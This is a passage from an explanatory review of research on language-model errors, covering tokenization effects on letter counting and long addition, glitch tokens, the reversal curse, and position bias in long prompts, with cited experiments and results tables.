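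A better test is to change the tokens while keeping the word the same. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Broken Tokens?* by entering each letter as its own token in Llama 3.1 8B. On questions about how often a letter occurs in a word, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5%, so separating the letters removed only about a fifth of the errors.

This probably understates the tokenizer's share, because the model had not seen text cut up in this way during training. Even so, three models kept between 62% and 91% of their usual performance across 20 benchmarks when every character was a separate token. But Llama often mistook unusual tokens for misspellings. When it had to choose the misspelled word from a pair in which the other word was correct but split into unusual tokens, it was right only 56% of the time, barely better than guessing.

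Other evidence suggests that separating the letters is not enough for a model to count them correctly. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* includes a transcript in which an ordinary transformer wrote out "S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y", looked for the r's, and answered that there were two. A single transcript proves little, but Dai and Fan found the same weakness on a large scale when models miscounted letters that were already separated by commas.

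*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 leading models could say how many r's are in "strawberry" but still made mistakes on slight variations of the question. Gemini, for example, answered incorrectly when "strawberry" had an extra r and the question included a distracting parenthesis. The paper also presents screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained models specifically on the strawberry question. If so, a correct answer to that question no longer shows that a model can count letters.

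The screenshots are a selection of failures, so we can't judge from them how common such mistakes are. In the letter-counting test on six recent models, nearly all the mistakes disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. The problem is therefore close to solved for ordinary words, even though these models still use tokens.

### Adding long numbers

Token boundaries have a much clearer effect on arithmetic. Singh and Strouse tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on adding seven- to nine-digit numbers, after showing them eight solved examples. They couldn't choose the tokens directly, so they put commas in the numbers to force the tokenizer to group the digits from the right. Zheng and colleagues later regrouped the digits without adding commas, and tested Llama 3.1 8B on addition and subtraction of ten-digit numbers.

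| Model | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 84.4% | 98.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5% | 70.2% |

Singh and Strouse found that GPT-3.5 did about as well with numbers written like 8#302#080 as with numbers written like 8,302,080. They replaced the commas with other symbols to test whether the training text could explain why commas helped. People usually write long numbers with commas, so the commas might have made the problems look more familiar, but hardly anybody writes 8#302#080.

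The extra symbols might also have helped by giving the model more forward passes before it had to finish its answer. But when the researchers put separators in the wrong places, grouping the digits from the left, accuracy didn't recover and often got worse. They also found no strong effect of how common the numbers were, which they estimated roughly from each token's place in the tokenizer's list.

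In a larger set of problems, GPT-3.5 did about equally well with both groupings when the answer had as many digits as one of the numbers being added. When the answer was a digit longer, grouping from the left put its tokens out of line with those of the numbers, and accuracy fell to 8%. In nearly all the wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. The fourth digit is the first one in the answer's second token, where the columns stop matching.

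Text statistics don't predict this. The wrong fourth digits were spread fairly evenly, with errors of one only slightly more common, so the model wasn't replacing rare answers with common ones. The number of carries made no clear difference either, though more carries make addition harder for people. Singh and Strouse take the regularity of the errors as a sign that the model was following a systematic but flawed procedure rather than loosely matching each problem to similar ones it had seen.

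The failure was still easy to fix. When GPT-3.5 first rewrote the problem with commas and then solved it, it did nearly as well as when the problem came with commas. Writing only the answer with commas helped less, so the model needed the better grouping in the problem itself.

The effect was also smaller in GPT-4, especially in the June 2023 version, but was larger again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse assume is a smaller model. Other developers had already avoided the problem by giving each digit its own token, as in the first two generations of Llama.

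### Same text, different tokens

Singh and Strouse describe the ideal experiment as training the same architecture on the same text several times, splitting numbers into tokens differently each time. They didn't run it because of the cost.

Lesci and colleagues found a less compute-intensive way to isolate the effect of a tokenizer. Byte-pair encoding adds tokens in order, and developers stop it at a round number such as 32,000. The string that would have been number 32,001 is almost as common as number 32,000, but the network receives it in two pieces. The researchers could therefore compare strings on either side of the cutoff, as an economist might compare students who just passed an exam with students who just failed it.

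They trained their own models because developers rarely publish which tokens would have come next. In a model with 57 million parameters, the average natural log probability of a string was −7.72 just inside the cutoff and −10.60 just outside. A string was therefore about 17 times as probable if it had its own token, compared with about 2.7 times in a model with 850 million parameters.

This is the strongest evidence that tokenizers matter in their own right, because the frequency of the strings hardly changes at the cutoff and so can't explain the jump. The evidence is about predicting words, though, not counting letters. The models were also tiny by today's standards. The effect was smaller in the 340-million-parameter model than in the smallest one, but it barely changed between 340 and 850 million, and more training did not remove it. We can't tell how large the effect is in a leading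 model.

Researchers can also vary how they split the same text during training. *StochasTok* describes a method that sometimes splits a token into smaller ones at random, so the network sees the same word in several forms. Models trained this way learned details of spelling that models with a standard tokenizer missed. This suggests that the usual architecture can learn spelling if its training exposes the connection between tokens and letters.

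The most drastic option is to have no fixed tokens. Some models read bytes, the basic units of stored text, and in English each letter is one byte. Reading every byte separately makes the input several times longer, so newer designs combine bytes into larger chunks inside the network. The Byte Latent Transformer, from Meta, starts a new chunk where the next byte is hard to predict, while H-Net learns where to split the bytes during training. *Bolmo* (2025) converts existing token-based models into ones that read bytes.

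If tokens cause spelling errors, models that don't rely on word pieces should make far fewer of them. McCoy and colleagues cite work in which such models coped better with typing errors, which can break a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens. But a byte model might also spell better because it does more computation for each letter, so better spelling would not prove that tokens alone cause the errors.

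According to Cosma and colleagues, models trained directly on characters or bytes learn more slowly and need more data. Singh and Strouse suspect that models without a tokenizer will also have weaknesses of their own.

### Tokens that the network never learned

The clearest tokenizer failures involve "glitch tokens", which make a model behave bizarrely. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found some in GPT-3 models in early 2023. The best-known is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. When asked to repeat it, ChatGPT answered "distribute".

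Networks probably mishandle some tokens because developers build the tokenizer before they train the network, and may use different text for each. A username that appears thousands of times in the tokenizer's sample gets its own token. If the network's training text leaves out the pages containing that username, the network never learns what to do with the token.

Even the seven-word sample above produces something similar. The letter b stays on the list, but once "berry" has its own token, b never appears by itself. A network trained on those seven words would learn nothing about the token b, although the letter occurs three times in the text.

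Rarity in the training text can't explain this kind of failure. An invented word that has never appeared anywhere is even rarer than a Reddit username, but models can usually repeat it because the tokenizer splits it into familiar pieces. We wouldn't expect a network that read individual letters to fail on either.

A related problem occurs when a prompt stops partway through a token. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) calls it the prompt boundary problem. In the seven-word sample, b is always followed by "erry", so a reader of the text could complete a prompt ending in b. But the network would give that continuation a low probability because it would never have seen the token b followed by the token "erry". Zheng and colleagues describe this as a serious problem that still affected leading models in 2025. The developers of DeepSeek-V3 tried to reduce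 it by randomly splitting some punctuation tokens during training.

In principle, developers can easily prevent glitch tokens by building the tokenizer from the training text or by removing tokens that the network will hardly ever see. Glitch tokens result from how developers put a model together, and they provide little evidence about what a transformer can learn.

### Does the tokenizer belong to the task or the machine?

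These results count against a task-level account only if the tokenizer is not part of the task, and one can reasonably argue that it is. Developers convert the text into tokens before training starts, and training penalizes the network for predicting the wrong token, not the wrong letter. On this view, the network's outer environment consists of token numbers. Someone who knew those numbers and how often each occurred could have predicted that a token missing from the training text would cause trouble.

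The tokenizer doesn't change which predictions are best. The penalty depends only on the probability of the text, and exact predictions give the text the same probability however developers split it into tokens. If two networks are trained on the same text with different tokenizers, any difference between them has to come from how hard it is to learn from each set of tokens.

It therefore makes more sense to count the tokenizer as part of the machine. Developers choose it before training, as they do the number of layers, and they can replace it without changing the training text. McCoy and colleagues also discuss it under architecture, even though their explanation of errors starts from the training task. If we do the same, an account based only on the training objective and the text could not have predicted GPT-3.5's wrong fourth digits or the username that ChatGPT couldn't repeat. Such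 an account does better with letter counting, where the scarcity of text about spelling is part of the explanation, though that scarcity matters only because the tokenizer hides the letters.

These spelling and number errors aren't architectural limits, even if we count the tokenizer as part of the model. With the same tokenizer, a model can add correctly after it rewrites the numbers with commas, and can count the letters in a word after it spells the word out.

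Developers build tokenizers from text statistics, so common strings are more likely to get their own tokens. This makes it hard to tell errors caused by tokenization from errors caused by how rarely a string appeared in training. If a model handles a common word better than a rare one, it may have seen the common word more often, or it may have received it as a single token. Comparing common and rare words can't separate these explanations, so researchers have to change the tokens while keeping the words the same, or compare strings that barely made it into the tokenizer's vocabulary with strings that barely missed it.

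## Facts learned in one direction only: the reversal curse

In 2023 GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but it couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) suspected that the cause was word order. Text about the family usually mentions the actor first, and a network that learns "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. The tokenizer is an unlikely cause, because both questions involve the same two names.

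### Invented directors and real mothers

Outsiders don't know exactly what was in GPT-4's training data, so Berglund and colleagues also ran a test with invented people, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They fine-tuned GPT-3, or trained the finished model further, on short statements about these people. The name always came before the description for 30 people and after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings.

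| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Reversed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because an exact description is harder to reproduce than a name. The model could have scored zero and still had partial knowledge, so the researchers also checked the probabilities it gave to names. When asked who directed "A Journey Through Time", GPT-3 gave Daphne Barrington no higher a probability than another invented name. Larger versions of GPT-3 did no better. The researchers also included facts about a third group of people in both orders, which might have taught the model that such statements can be reversed, but this didn't help either.

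After three worked examples, GPT-3 models of every size reversed at least 96% of the statements given in the prompt. So they failed only when they had to retrieve a statement from their weights.

In the test on real people, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named a parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. When they asked for the child of each parent, it succeeded 33% of the time, even though it had ten tries at each question and needed only one correct answer. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, which could explain some of the gap. But the first Llama models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming parents than children.

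In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) repeated the fine-tuning test on newer models. Qwen-3.5 4B learned the forward facts almost perfectly in four of five tests, but answered only 0–3% of the reversed questions correctly. Qwen-2.5 7B scored 0.5–2.3% on the reversed questions, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 2–16%. Qwen-3.5 can reason before answering, but the researchers limited answers to 32 tokens, which left little room for reasoning. More room might not have helped much, because a model asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is would have to come up with Tom Cruise's name before it could write "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and use that to answer.

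These models are small. Leading models train on far more text, which contains more facts in both orders. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that even trillions of tokens don't solve the problem, because a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely. A rare fact may appear in only one order. Tom Cruise's mother is probably no longer a useful example, since articles about the reversal curse have often put her name before his.

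### What training on "A is B" changes

Take the shortest possible text, with A as its first word and B as its second. The training penalty for it is

−log P(first word is A) − log P(second word is B, given that the first is A)

To answer the reversed question, the network needs a high value for

P(second word is A, given that the first is B)

The penalty is the same whatever probability the network gives to A after B, so the objective doesn't measure how well the network answers the reversed question.

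The trained network does contain the answer indirectly. Someone could find Daphne Barrington by putting each of the invented names before "is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and checking which name made those words most probable. Similarly, a phone book contains the name for every number, but a reader who has only the number must search entry by entry.

Berglund and colleagues point out that a learner could reasonably update what it stores about both A and B. The training procedure instead adjusts each weight only to improve the prediction the network has just made, which was B from A.

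Jeon and colleagues prove that, in a very simple left-to-right network whose weights start at zero, the probability of B after A approaches 1 as training continues, while the probability of A after B stays at chance level, exactly 1/*V*, where *V* is the number of words in the vocabulary. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) had already analysed this one-sided learning, with experiments that varied the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary.

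Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, show where the gap appears in the weights, and how to fill it. Suppose that the training text contains only "Alice's husband is Bob" and "Carol's husband is Dan". The network has one layer, each name is one token, and attention always gives the name and the relation equal weight. What the network learns about names is then a table of numbers, which shows how much each name in the question raises the score of each possible answer:

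| Answer | Alice in question | Carol in question | Bob in question | Dan in question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom-left block, which holds the husbands, now has nonzero values, but the top-right block, which would hold the wives, is still zero. The exact solution also adds a constant to every number in a block, which can't favour one wife over the other. The network therefore gives Alice and Carol the same score when asked for Bob's wife.

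The two training sentences don't require those zeros, because any numbers in the top right block would fit them equally well. The zeros come from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights. In this network it tends towards the smallest table that fits the text, as measured by the nuclear norm. For a table with *a* and *b* in its top row and *c* and *d* in its bottom row, the nuclear norm is

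√(*a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*² + 2|*ad* − *bc*|)

For Alice and Bob, let *g* be the number that would let the network get from Bob to Alice:

```
                Alice in question   Bob in question
Answer Alice            0                  g
Answer Bob              1                  0
```

If *g* isn't negative, the norm is √(1 + *g*² + 2*g*), or 1 + *g*. It is smallest when *g* is 0, so the network learns nothing about Bob's wife.

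Ma and colleagues then add sentences that seem useless, such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". They call these an identity bridge. To fit them, the network needs positive numbers on the diagonal:

```
                Alice in question   Bob in question
Answer Alice            1                  g
Answer Bob              1                  1
```

For *g* between 0 and 1, the norm is now √(4 + (1 − *g*)²). Filling the empty corner of the table therefore lowers the norm, from 2.24 when *g* is 0 to 2 when *g* is 1. Other terms matter in the full table, but Ma and colleagues prove that *g* stays above zero and that Alice gets the highest score.

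The proof makes the task much easier by assuming that the vector for "wife" is the exact opposite of the vector for "husband", so the network starts with the two relations encoded as inverses. The method worked less well on a real model, Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on 100 invented couples. It raised accuracy on reversed questions from about zero to about 50%. Accuracy was nearly 100% for names of one token but 10% for names of three tokens.

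The sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" had no effect on the real model. The researchers had to use "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which is much closer to the reversed question but still doesn't state who married whom. The result also depended on weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training. With the same sentences, accuracy was 12% with weight decay at 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45.

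### Does the left-to-right objective predict the failure?

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, call the failure inherent in next-token prediction. They start from the fact that the probability of a text can be split up in any order:

P(A) × P(B, given A) = P(B) × P(A, given B)

An exact model of the text would satisfy this equation, but a network trained left to right learns only the factors on its left side. Kitouni and colleagues tested this by training networks on invented key-value pairs with four objectives. They then asked the networks for the value given the key (forward) or the key given the value (backward).

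| Objective | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 100% | 0% |
| Predict the next token, in normal text and in text with its tokens reversed | 100% | 0% |
| Fill in blanks, with a fixed share of tokens hidden | 21% | 22% |
| Fill in blanks, with a random share of tokens hidden | 100% | 100% |

Training on reversed text fails as a remedy when every token is reversed, because "Daphne Barrington" becomes "Barrington Daphne". The network learns to write the surname first, but the question requires the first name first. When the researchers reversed the order of the keys and values but kept each one intact, the network solved the task. Golovneva and colleagues apply the same remedy to ordinary text, where somebody first has to identify the names.

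Blanking out a fixed share of the tokens usually leaves part of a long name visible, so the network rarely has to produce the whole name from the description. Choosing the share at random sometimes hides the whole name.

Kitouni and colleagues found much the same when they used one architecture for all the training objectives, which is good evidence that the objective matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) had reported a similar contrast between finished models. GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, got about 80% of backward questions right, compared with 0% for Llama. The benefit was smaller on Wikipedia articles, where small networks that Kitouni and colleagues trained to fill in random blanks got 7.9% of backward questions right, compared with 4.3% for networks trained on next-token prediction. The networks trained to fill in blanks did slightly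 worse on forward questions.

The equation doesn't show that someone who knew only the objective and the text could have predicted the failure. In the equation, P(A, given B) is the probability that the first word was A if the second is B. The reversed question is about a different text, one that begins with B, and even an exact model of sentences that begin with A wouldn't determine how likely A is to follow B there. To predict the failure, we also have to assume that the network won't generalize from one kind of sentence to the other.

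A network could avoid the reversal curse, even with the same training text and objective, if it stored one vector for each name and scored each pair of names by multiplying their vectors. Multiplication gives the same result in either order, so raising the score of Bob after Alice would also raise the score of Alice after Bob. But after reading "Alice likes Bob", this network would also predict that Bob likes Alice, which doesn't follow. Kitouni and colleagues found that a network trained on reversed sentences that weren't marked as reversed made this kind of mistake 44% of the time.

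A defender of the objective-based account could reply that writers often state a fact both ways, so when "A is B" appears in the training text, "B is A" is more likely to appear somewhere in it too. Berglund and colleagues make this point and conclude that language models are poor at learning how to learn from their text. A perfect predictor, the standard that exposed the unexplained noise in McCoy and colleagues' teleological approach, would therefore not have the reversal curse. A real network can reach the same low penalty by memorizing both versions of every fact that appears both ways, so training allows it to learn the general rule but doesn't force it to.

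### When transformers do learn to reverse

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found conditions in which ordinary transformers learn the rule. They gave each invented person and each relation its own single vector, so the network never had to process a name in pieces. The training text contained facts about one group of people in both directions and about another group in only one. The researchers then tested the network on the missing direction.

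Each answer's score was 1 divided by the rank of the correct person in the network's list, so ranking that person second gave a score of 0.5. Networks with 1 to 18 layers averaged between 0.81 and 0.98. These networks had the usual causal mask and left-to-right objective, so neither makes reversal impossible.

Wang and Sun then gave each person a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with ten people sharing each token. Accuracy on reversed questions fell to 0.0%, regardless of the number of layers.

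Wang and Sun attribute the reversal curse to the way transformers represent concepts. A transformer recognizes a name in the question in its lower layers, but it assembles the name it will write in its upper layers. Wang and Sun think these two representations of the same person stay unconnected, so what the network learned about Mary Lee Pfeiffer as an answer doesn't help when her name is in the question. They also think people with similar names interfere with each other during training, because an adjustment to one person's representation changes the others. They see both problems as forms of the binding problem, which Campbell and colleagues had found in models that confused coloured letters.

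To test this, researchers built a network that predicts the internal vector for a whole person instead of the next token. It learned to reverse facts, but did worse with more layers and when more people's names shared a token. Adding a memory layer that gave each name nearly its own slot improved the results a lot. An ordinary transformer with the same memory layer still failed to reverse facts.

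These results fit the binding account, as does Ma and colleagues' finding that longer names are harder to reverse. But predicting a vector instead of a token changes both the objective and the design, so we can't tell which change made the network succeed. The researchers also had to build in where each name begins and ends, and that each name belongs to one person, which ordinary text doesn't specify.

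### Models that fill in blanks

Masked diffusion models offer a larger test of the objective. Their developers hide a random share of the tokens in a text and train the network to restore them. The network writes by filling in blanks over several passes. It has no causal mask, so each position can use the text on both sides. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned one such model, LLaDA 8B, on the same one-way facts they gave Qwen-3.5. In the tests on parents and children and on a broader set of facts, LLaDA answered 44–82% of the reversed questions correctly, while Qwen answered 0–3%.

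This result seems to support the objective-based account, but Jeon and colleagues argue that the explanation is incomplete. Hiding the first word of "A is B" trains the network to find A when B is to the right of the blank, whereas in the reversed question B is to the left. The objective doesn't explain why training on one order should help with the other.

The researchers argue that the network stores the association between B and A separately from information about B's position. They tested this with one-layer networks on strings of ten symbols, each containing a pair such as d and D, with zeros in the other places. In training, d always came before D. At test time, the order was reversed, and the network had to restore d. The researchers kept the objective and the strings the same and changed only how the network represents position.

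| How the network represents position | Trained order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| A vector for each position, added to the symbol's own vector | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| A rotation that affects only attention (RoPE) | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| A distance penalty that affects only attention (ALiBi) | 99.7% | 99.8% |

In the first version, the network ties what it learns about D to D's position in training. In the other two, position affects only how much attention D receives. All three fitted the training strings almost perfectly, so nobody could have predicted their different results from the objective and the text. A left-to-right network of the same size scored 0% on the reversed order, as the theorem predicts.

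The reversal curse also affects diffusion models. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained the diffusion model LLaDA on statements such as "A's parent is B" and then asked it about them in four ways.

| Question | Answer needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | B | 92.0% |
| Whose child is A? | B | 24.5% |
| Who is B's child? | A | 46.7% |
| Whose parent is B? | A | 24.9% |

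He and colleagues blame several things, including training that splits names into pieces and data that give facts in only one order. The second row is surprising because "Whose child is A?" has the same answer that the training statements gave, yet LLaDA did worse on it than on one of the reversed questions. Some apparent reversal failures are therefore failures to handle new wording, and tests with only one wording for each direction can't separate the two.

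Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, asked which part of fill-in-the-blank training reduces the reversal curse. They trained BERT, an older model that reads in both directions, to fill in blanks. They also adapted the method to Gemma 3 4B, which reads from left to right, by putting a copy with something missing before each full sentence. One such copy was a blank followed by "is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Gemma then had to predict the full sentence token by token, so it had already read the description when it reached the name.

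BERT answered 86.4% of reversed questions about Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities correctly, and Gemma answered 45.0%. Gemma still used a causal mask and predicted one token at a time, so by the definitions used here, the reversal curse is a fixable gap rather than an architectural limit.

Both scores fell to zero when the researchers blanked out other parts of the sentence but never the name. Even BERT, which reads in both directions, had to practise producing the name that the reversed question would ask for. Coda-Forno and colleagues call this name the source. A blank-filling network that they trained from scratch on simpler made-up facts succeeded reliably only if training sometimes hid the source and sometimes hid the other name.

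This supports Kitouni and colleagues' view that the reversal curse depends on which tokens a network has to predict, but the requirement may be looser than they suggest. Ma and colleagues never trained their model to produce "Alice" from "Bob", but they did train it to produce "Alice" as the answer to a question about Alice's husband. That was enough for the model to get from Bob to Alice for about half of the couples.

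Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for signs that a successful network stores a fact once and reads it in either direction. They compared its internal vectors just before it answered the forward question with those just before it answered the reversed one, and found them far apart. In Gemma, a simple classifier couldn't tell whether a step between vectors led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. They conclude that the network probably stores the two directions as separate entries.

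This evidence is weaker than it looks. The network is about to write a different name in each case, so its vectors should differ somewhat even if it stores the fact only once. The classifier was also limited to detecting linear patterns, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Learning from a prompt and learning from training

Berglund and colleagues had tested models with single statements in the prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison with training fairer by putting the whole dataset of invented celebrities into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model chose the right name for nearly every description, but almost never did so after fine-tuning on the same dataset.

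The model had to choose from four names, so guessing would have scored about 25%. The fine-tuned model scored lower because it always preferred names it had learned to produce as answers to other descriptions. McCoy and colleagues' formula would lead us to expect this kind of mistake when the network can infer nothing about the name from the description.

Fine-tuned networks did answer reversed questions somewhat above chance when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with short articles about a made-up classification of animals and objects, using nonsense words in place of real ones. In real words, a network that has read "birds include eagles" may also have read that eagles have wings, which would give it another way to connect eagles with birds. Tests that use isolated facts about invented celebrities are the hardest case, and probably exaggerate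 how badly models reverse facts that many texts discuss.

The researchers then used the model's ability to draw inferences from statements in its prompt to improve its training. They had a language model write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from the training statements, and added these to the fine-tuning text. Accuracy on the reversed celebrity questions rose to nearly the level reached when the statements were in the prompt. This is a practical remedy, but because it adds the reversed statements to the training text, it doesn't explain why the network couldn't infer them itself.

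### What would settle the dispute

The accounts make different predictions about an experiment that nobody seems to have run in full. Researchers would train several kinds of network on the same text, with ordinary names of several tokens and most facts stated in both directions, and would vary the design and the objective separately. If left-to-right prediction is the cause, every design trained that way should fail to reverse the facts stated in only one direction. If binding is the cause, a design that connects a person's name in the question with the same name in the answer should succeed while still predicting ordinary tokens. If the training procedure determines the result where the objective does not, changing only settings such as weight decay should change the result, as it did for Ma and colleagues.

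Researchers could start with two results that conflict. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a left-to-right network from scratch on 39,800 statements about 1,000 invented entities. All but 200 of the facts appeared in both directions, yet the network answered almost none of the reversed questions about those 200. Wang and Sun trained networks on a similar mixture of facts, and these mostly succeeded. They trained for three million steps, used at least 2,500 entities for learning the rule, and reported each network's best result during training. Any of these differences could matter. If longer training alone removes the failure, the training objective can't be the cause.

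Testing whether a network stores a fact once or twice requires a different experiment. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers edited a fact inside a model and found that the forward answer could change while the reversed answer stayed the same. Researchers could make the same kind of edit in a network that has learned to answer in both directions. If they edit only the forward fact about who directed "A Journey Through Time" and the reversed answer changes too, the network probably stores the fact once.

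## Position in the text: why beginnings and ends are used better than middles

The reversal curse depends on word order in the training text, but order also matters inside a prompt. Suppose someone gives a language model twenty documents and asks a question that only one of them answers. The model may answer correctly if that document comes first or last, and wrongly if it comes eleventh. People who study a list of words also remember the first and last ones best, and psychologists call these two effects primacy and recency.

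### The U-shaped curve

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, measured this with 2,655 questions people typed into Google. For each question, they took one Wikipedia passage that contained the answer and added 9, 19 or 29 passages that a search system had ranked as relevant but that didn't contain the answer. Then they changed only the position of the passage with the answer.

Most models did best when the answer was in the first or last passage and worst when it was in between, so a graph of accuracy against position looks like a U. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 88.3% of the time when it received only the passage containing the answer, and 56.1% when it received no passages and had to rely on memory. With 20 or 30 passages, its accuracy could fall by more than 20 points depending on where the answer was, and in the worst position it was lower than with no passages.

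"Lost in the Middle" also tested a much simpler task, in which models were given up to 300 pairs of long random codes and asked which code went with a given one. Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect, but a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to 45.6% accuracy when the pair was in the worst position. The same model got everything right when the question came before the list as well as after it. This helps because the causal mask lets each position use only earlier text, so when the question comes only at the end, the network has to process every pair without any information about which one it will need. But repeating the question made little difference when the models had to search passages, so the lack of an early question can't be the main cause of the U there.

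Training the models to follow instructions did not cause the U-shaped curve either, since MPT-30B showed it both before and after that training. Not every model had the curve, though. The smallest Llama 2 model did better only with information at the end of its input, while the two larger ones did better with information at either end.

### Position, length and competing text

Some later models have almost no position bias when they only need to find a fact. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, inserted invented facts about fictional characters into Balzac's novels, at ten depths and in texts of ten lengths. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 found nearly all of them at every depth, and Gemini did so in texts of up to a million tokens. GPT-5 mini's accuracy dropped to about 80% for facts halfway through the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 was still clearly less accurate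 in the middle than at either end, and when a question required an inference from the facts, its accuracy in the middle was close to 50%.

Position bias is greater on harder tasks, including in newer models. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put a school mathematics problem in the middle or at the end of a long prompt and filled the rest with other problems or ordinary prose. The table gives the percentage of 50 problems that each model solved. MiMo-v2-Flash is older than the other four models.

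| Model | Among solved problems, 64,000 tokens: end | Middle | Among unanswered problems, 8,000 tokens: end | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% | 8% | 98% | 22% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 68% | 100% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 96% | 100% | 68% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% | 98% | 100% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% | 96% | 98% | 78% |

These results depend on the surrounding text as well as on position and length. At 64,000 tokens, MiMo-v2-Flash lost 88 points when the problem was in the middle of a prompt filled with solved problems, but it did slightly better in the middle than at the end when the rest of the prompt was ordinary prose. In the five older models, 76% of wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to another problem in the prompt, compared with 22% at the end.

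Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their unanswered problems may interfere with the target for reasons that have little to do with position. They also never put the target at the beginning, so their results don't show whether these models use beginnings and ends better than middles.

Two other experiments separate the effect of length from that of content. In the first, reported in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), Yinuo Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in up to 32,000 tokens of text and asked small open models for the code. When the filler was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time at every length from 8,000 tokens up. When the filler was similar sentences about secret codes, its accuracy fell to 11–21%.

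The formula for attention may explain why irrelevant text does so little harm. Suppose 30,000 irrelevant tokens each match the question only a hundred-thousandth as well as the right sentence does. Together they get 0.3 times as much weight as the right sentence, so it keeps 77% of the attention. If three other sentences matched the question as well as the right one, it would keep only 25%.

The 11% is less alarming than it looks, because the filler also contained other codes for the river, about fifty in the longest texts. No reader could have known which one was the right answer. In texts of up to 2,000 tokens, sentences that gave codes for other things lowered performance only slightly.

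The second experiment, *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026), used stronger models and shortened prompts to a quarter of their length in two ways. On a test that scattered the relevant sentences through up to 32,000 tokens of prose from books, GPT-5.5 scored 92% with the full text. Cutting out the middle regardless of content reduced its score to 31%, mostly because the cut removed facts the model needed. When only irrelevant text was cut, it scored 95%. Claude Opus 4.7 also scored about the same without the irrelevant text, while two smaller Claude models improved. On this test, then, tens of thousands of irrelevant tokens barely affected the strongest models' scores.

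The shape of the curve also depends on the task. In *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark for long texts, accuracy was lowest in the middle on tasks involving single words or whole paragraphs. When models had to fill in a missing sentence, most did best in the middle, probably because they relied on words that the sentence shared with its neighbours.

### Why the architecture favours the first token and the last

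In every layer of an untrained network, each position roughly averages everything the causal mask lets it read, because the queries and keys are random and no position matches better than any other. In a text of three tokens, the first position reads only itself, the second averages the first two tokens, and the third averages all three. The network predicts the next token from the third position, which after one layer contains roughly equal parts of each token.

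In the second layer, the third position averages the three positions again. By now the first token's information is in all three vectors, while the third token's information is only in its own. The first token's share is therefore

⅓ × (1 + ½ + ⅓) = 61%

The second token gets 28% and the third 11%. Early tokens get larger shares because more routes lead from them to the end of the text, and each added layer multiplies those routes. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) proves that in a network with only attention, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the text.

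Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives a formula for long texts. Let *x* be a token's position as a fraction of the text, so that 0.5 is the midpoint, and let *H* be the number of layers. The token's influence on the final position is

(ln 1/*x*)^(*H* − 1) ÷ (*H* − 1)!

Influence always averages 1 over the whole text, so a value above 1 means more than an equal share. With four layers, a token 1% of the way through has an influence of (ln 100)³ ÷ 3!, which is 97.7 ÷ 6, or about 16.3. At the midpoint, the influence is (ln 2)³ ÷ 3!, or about 0.06.

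| Layers | *x* = 0.01 | *x* = 0.1 | *x* = 0.5 | *x* = 0.9 |
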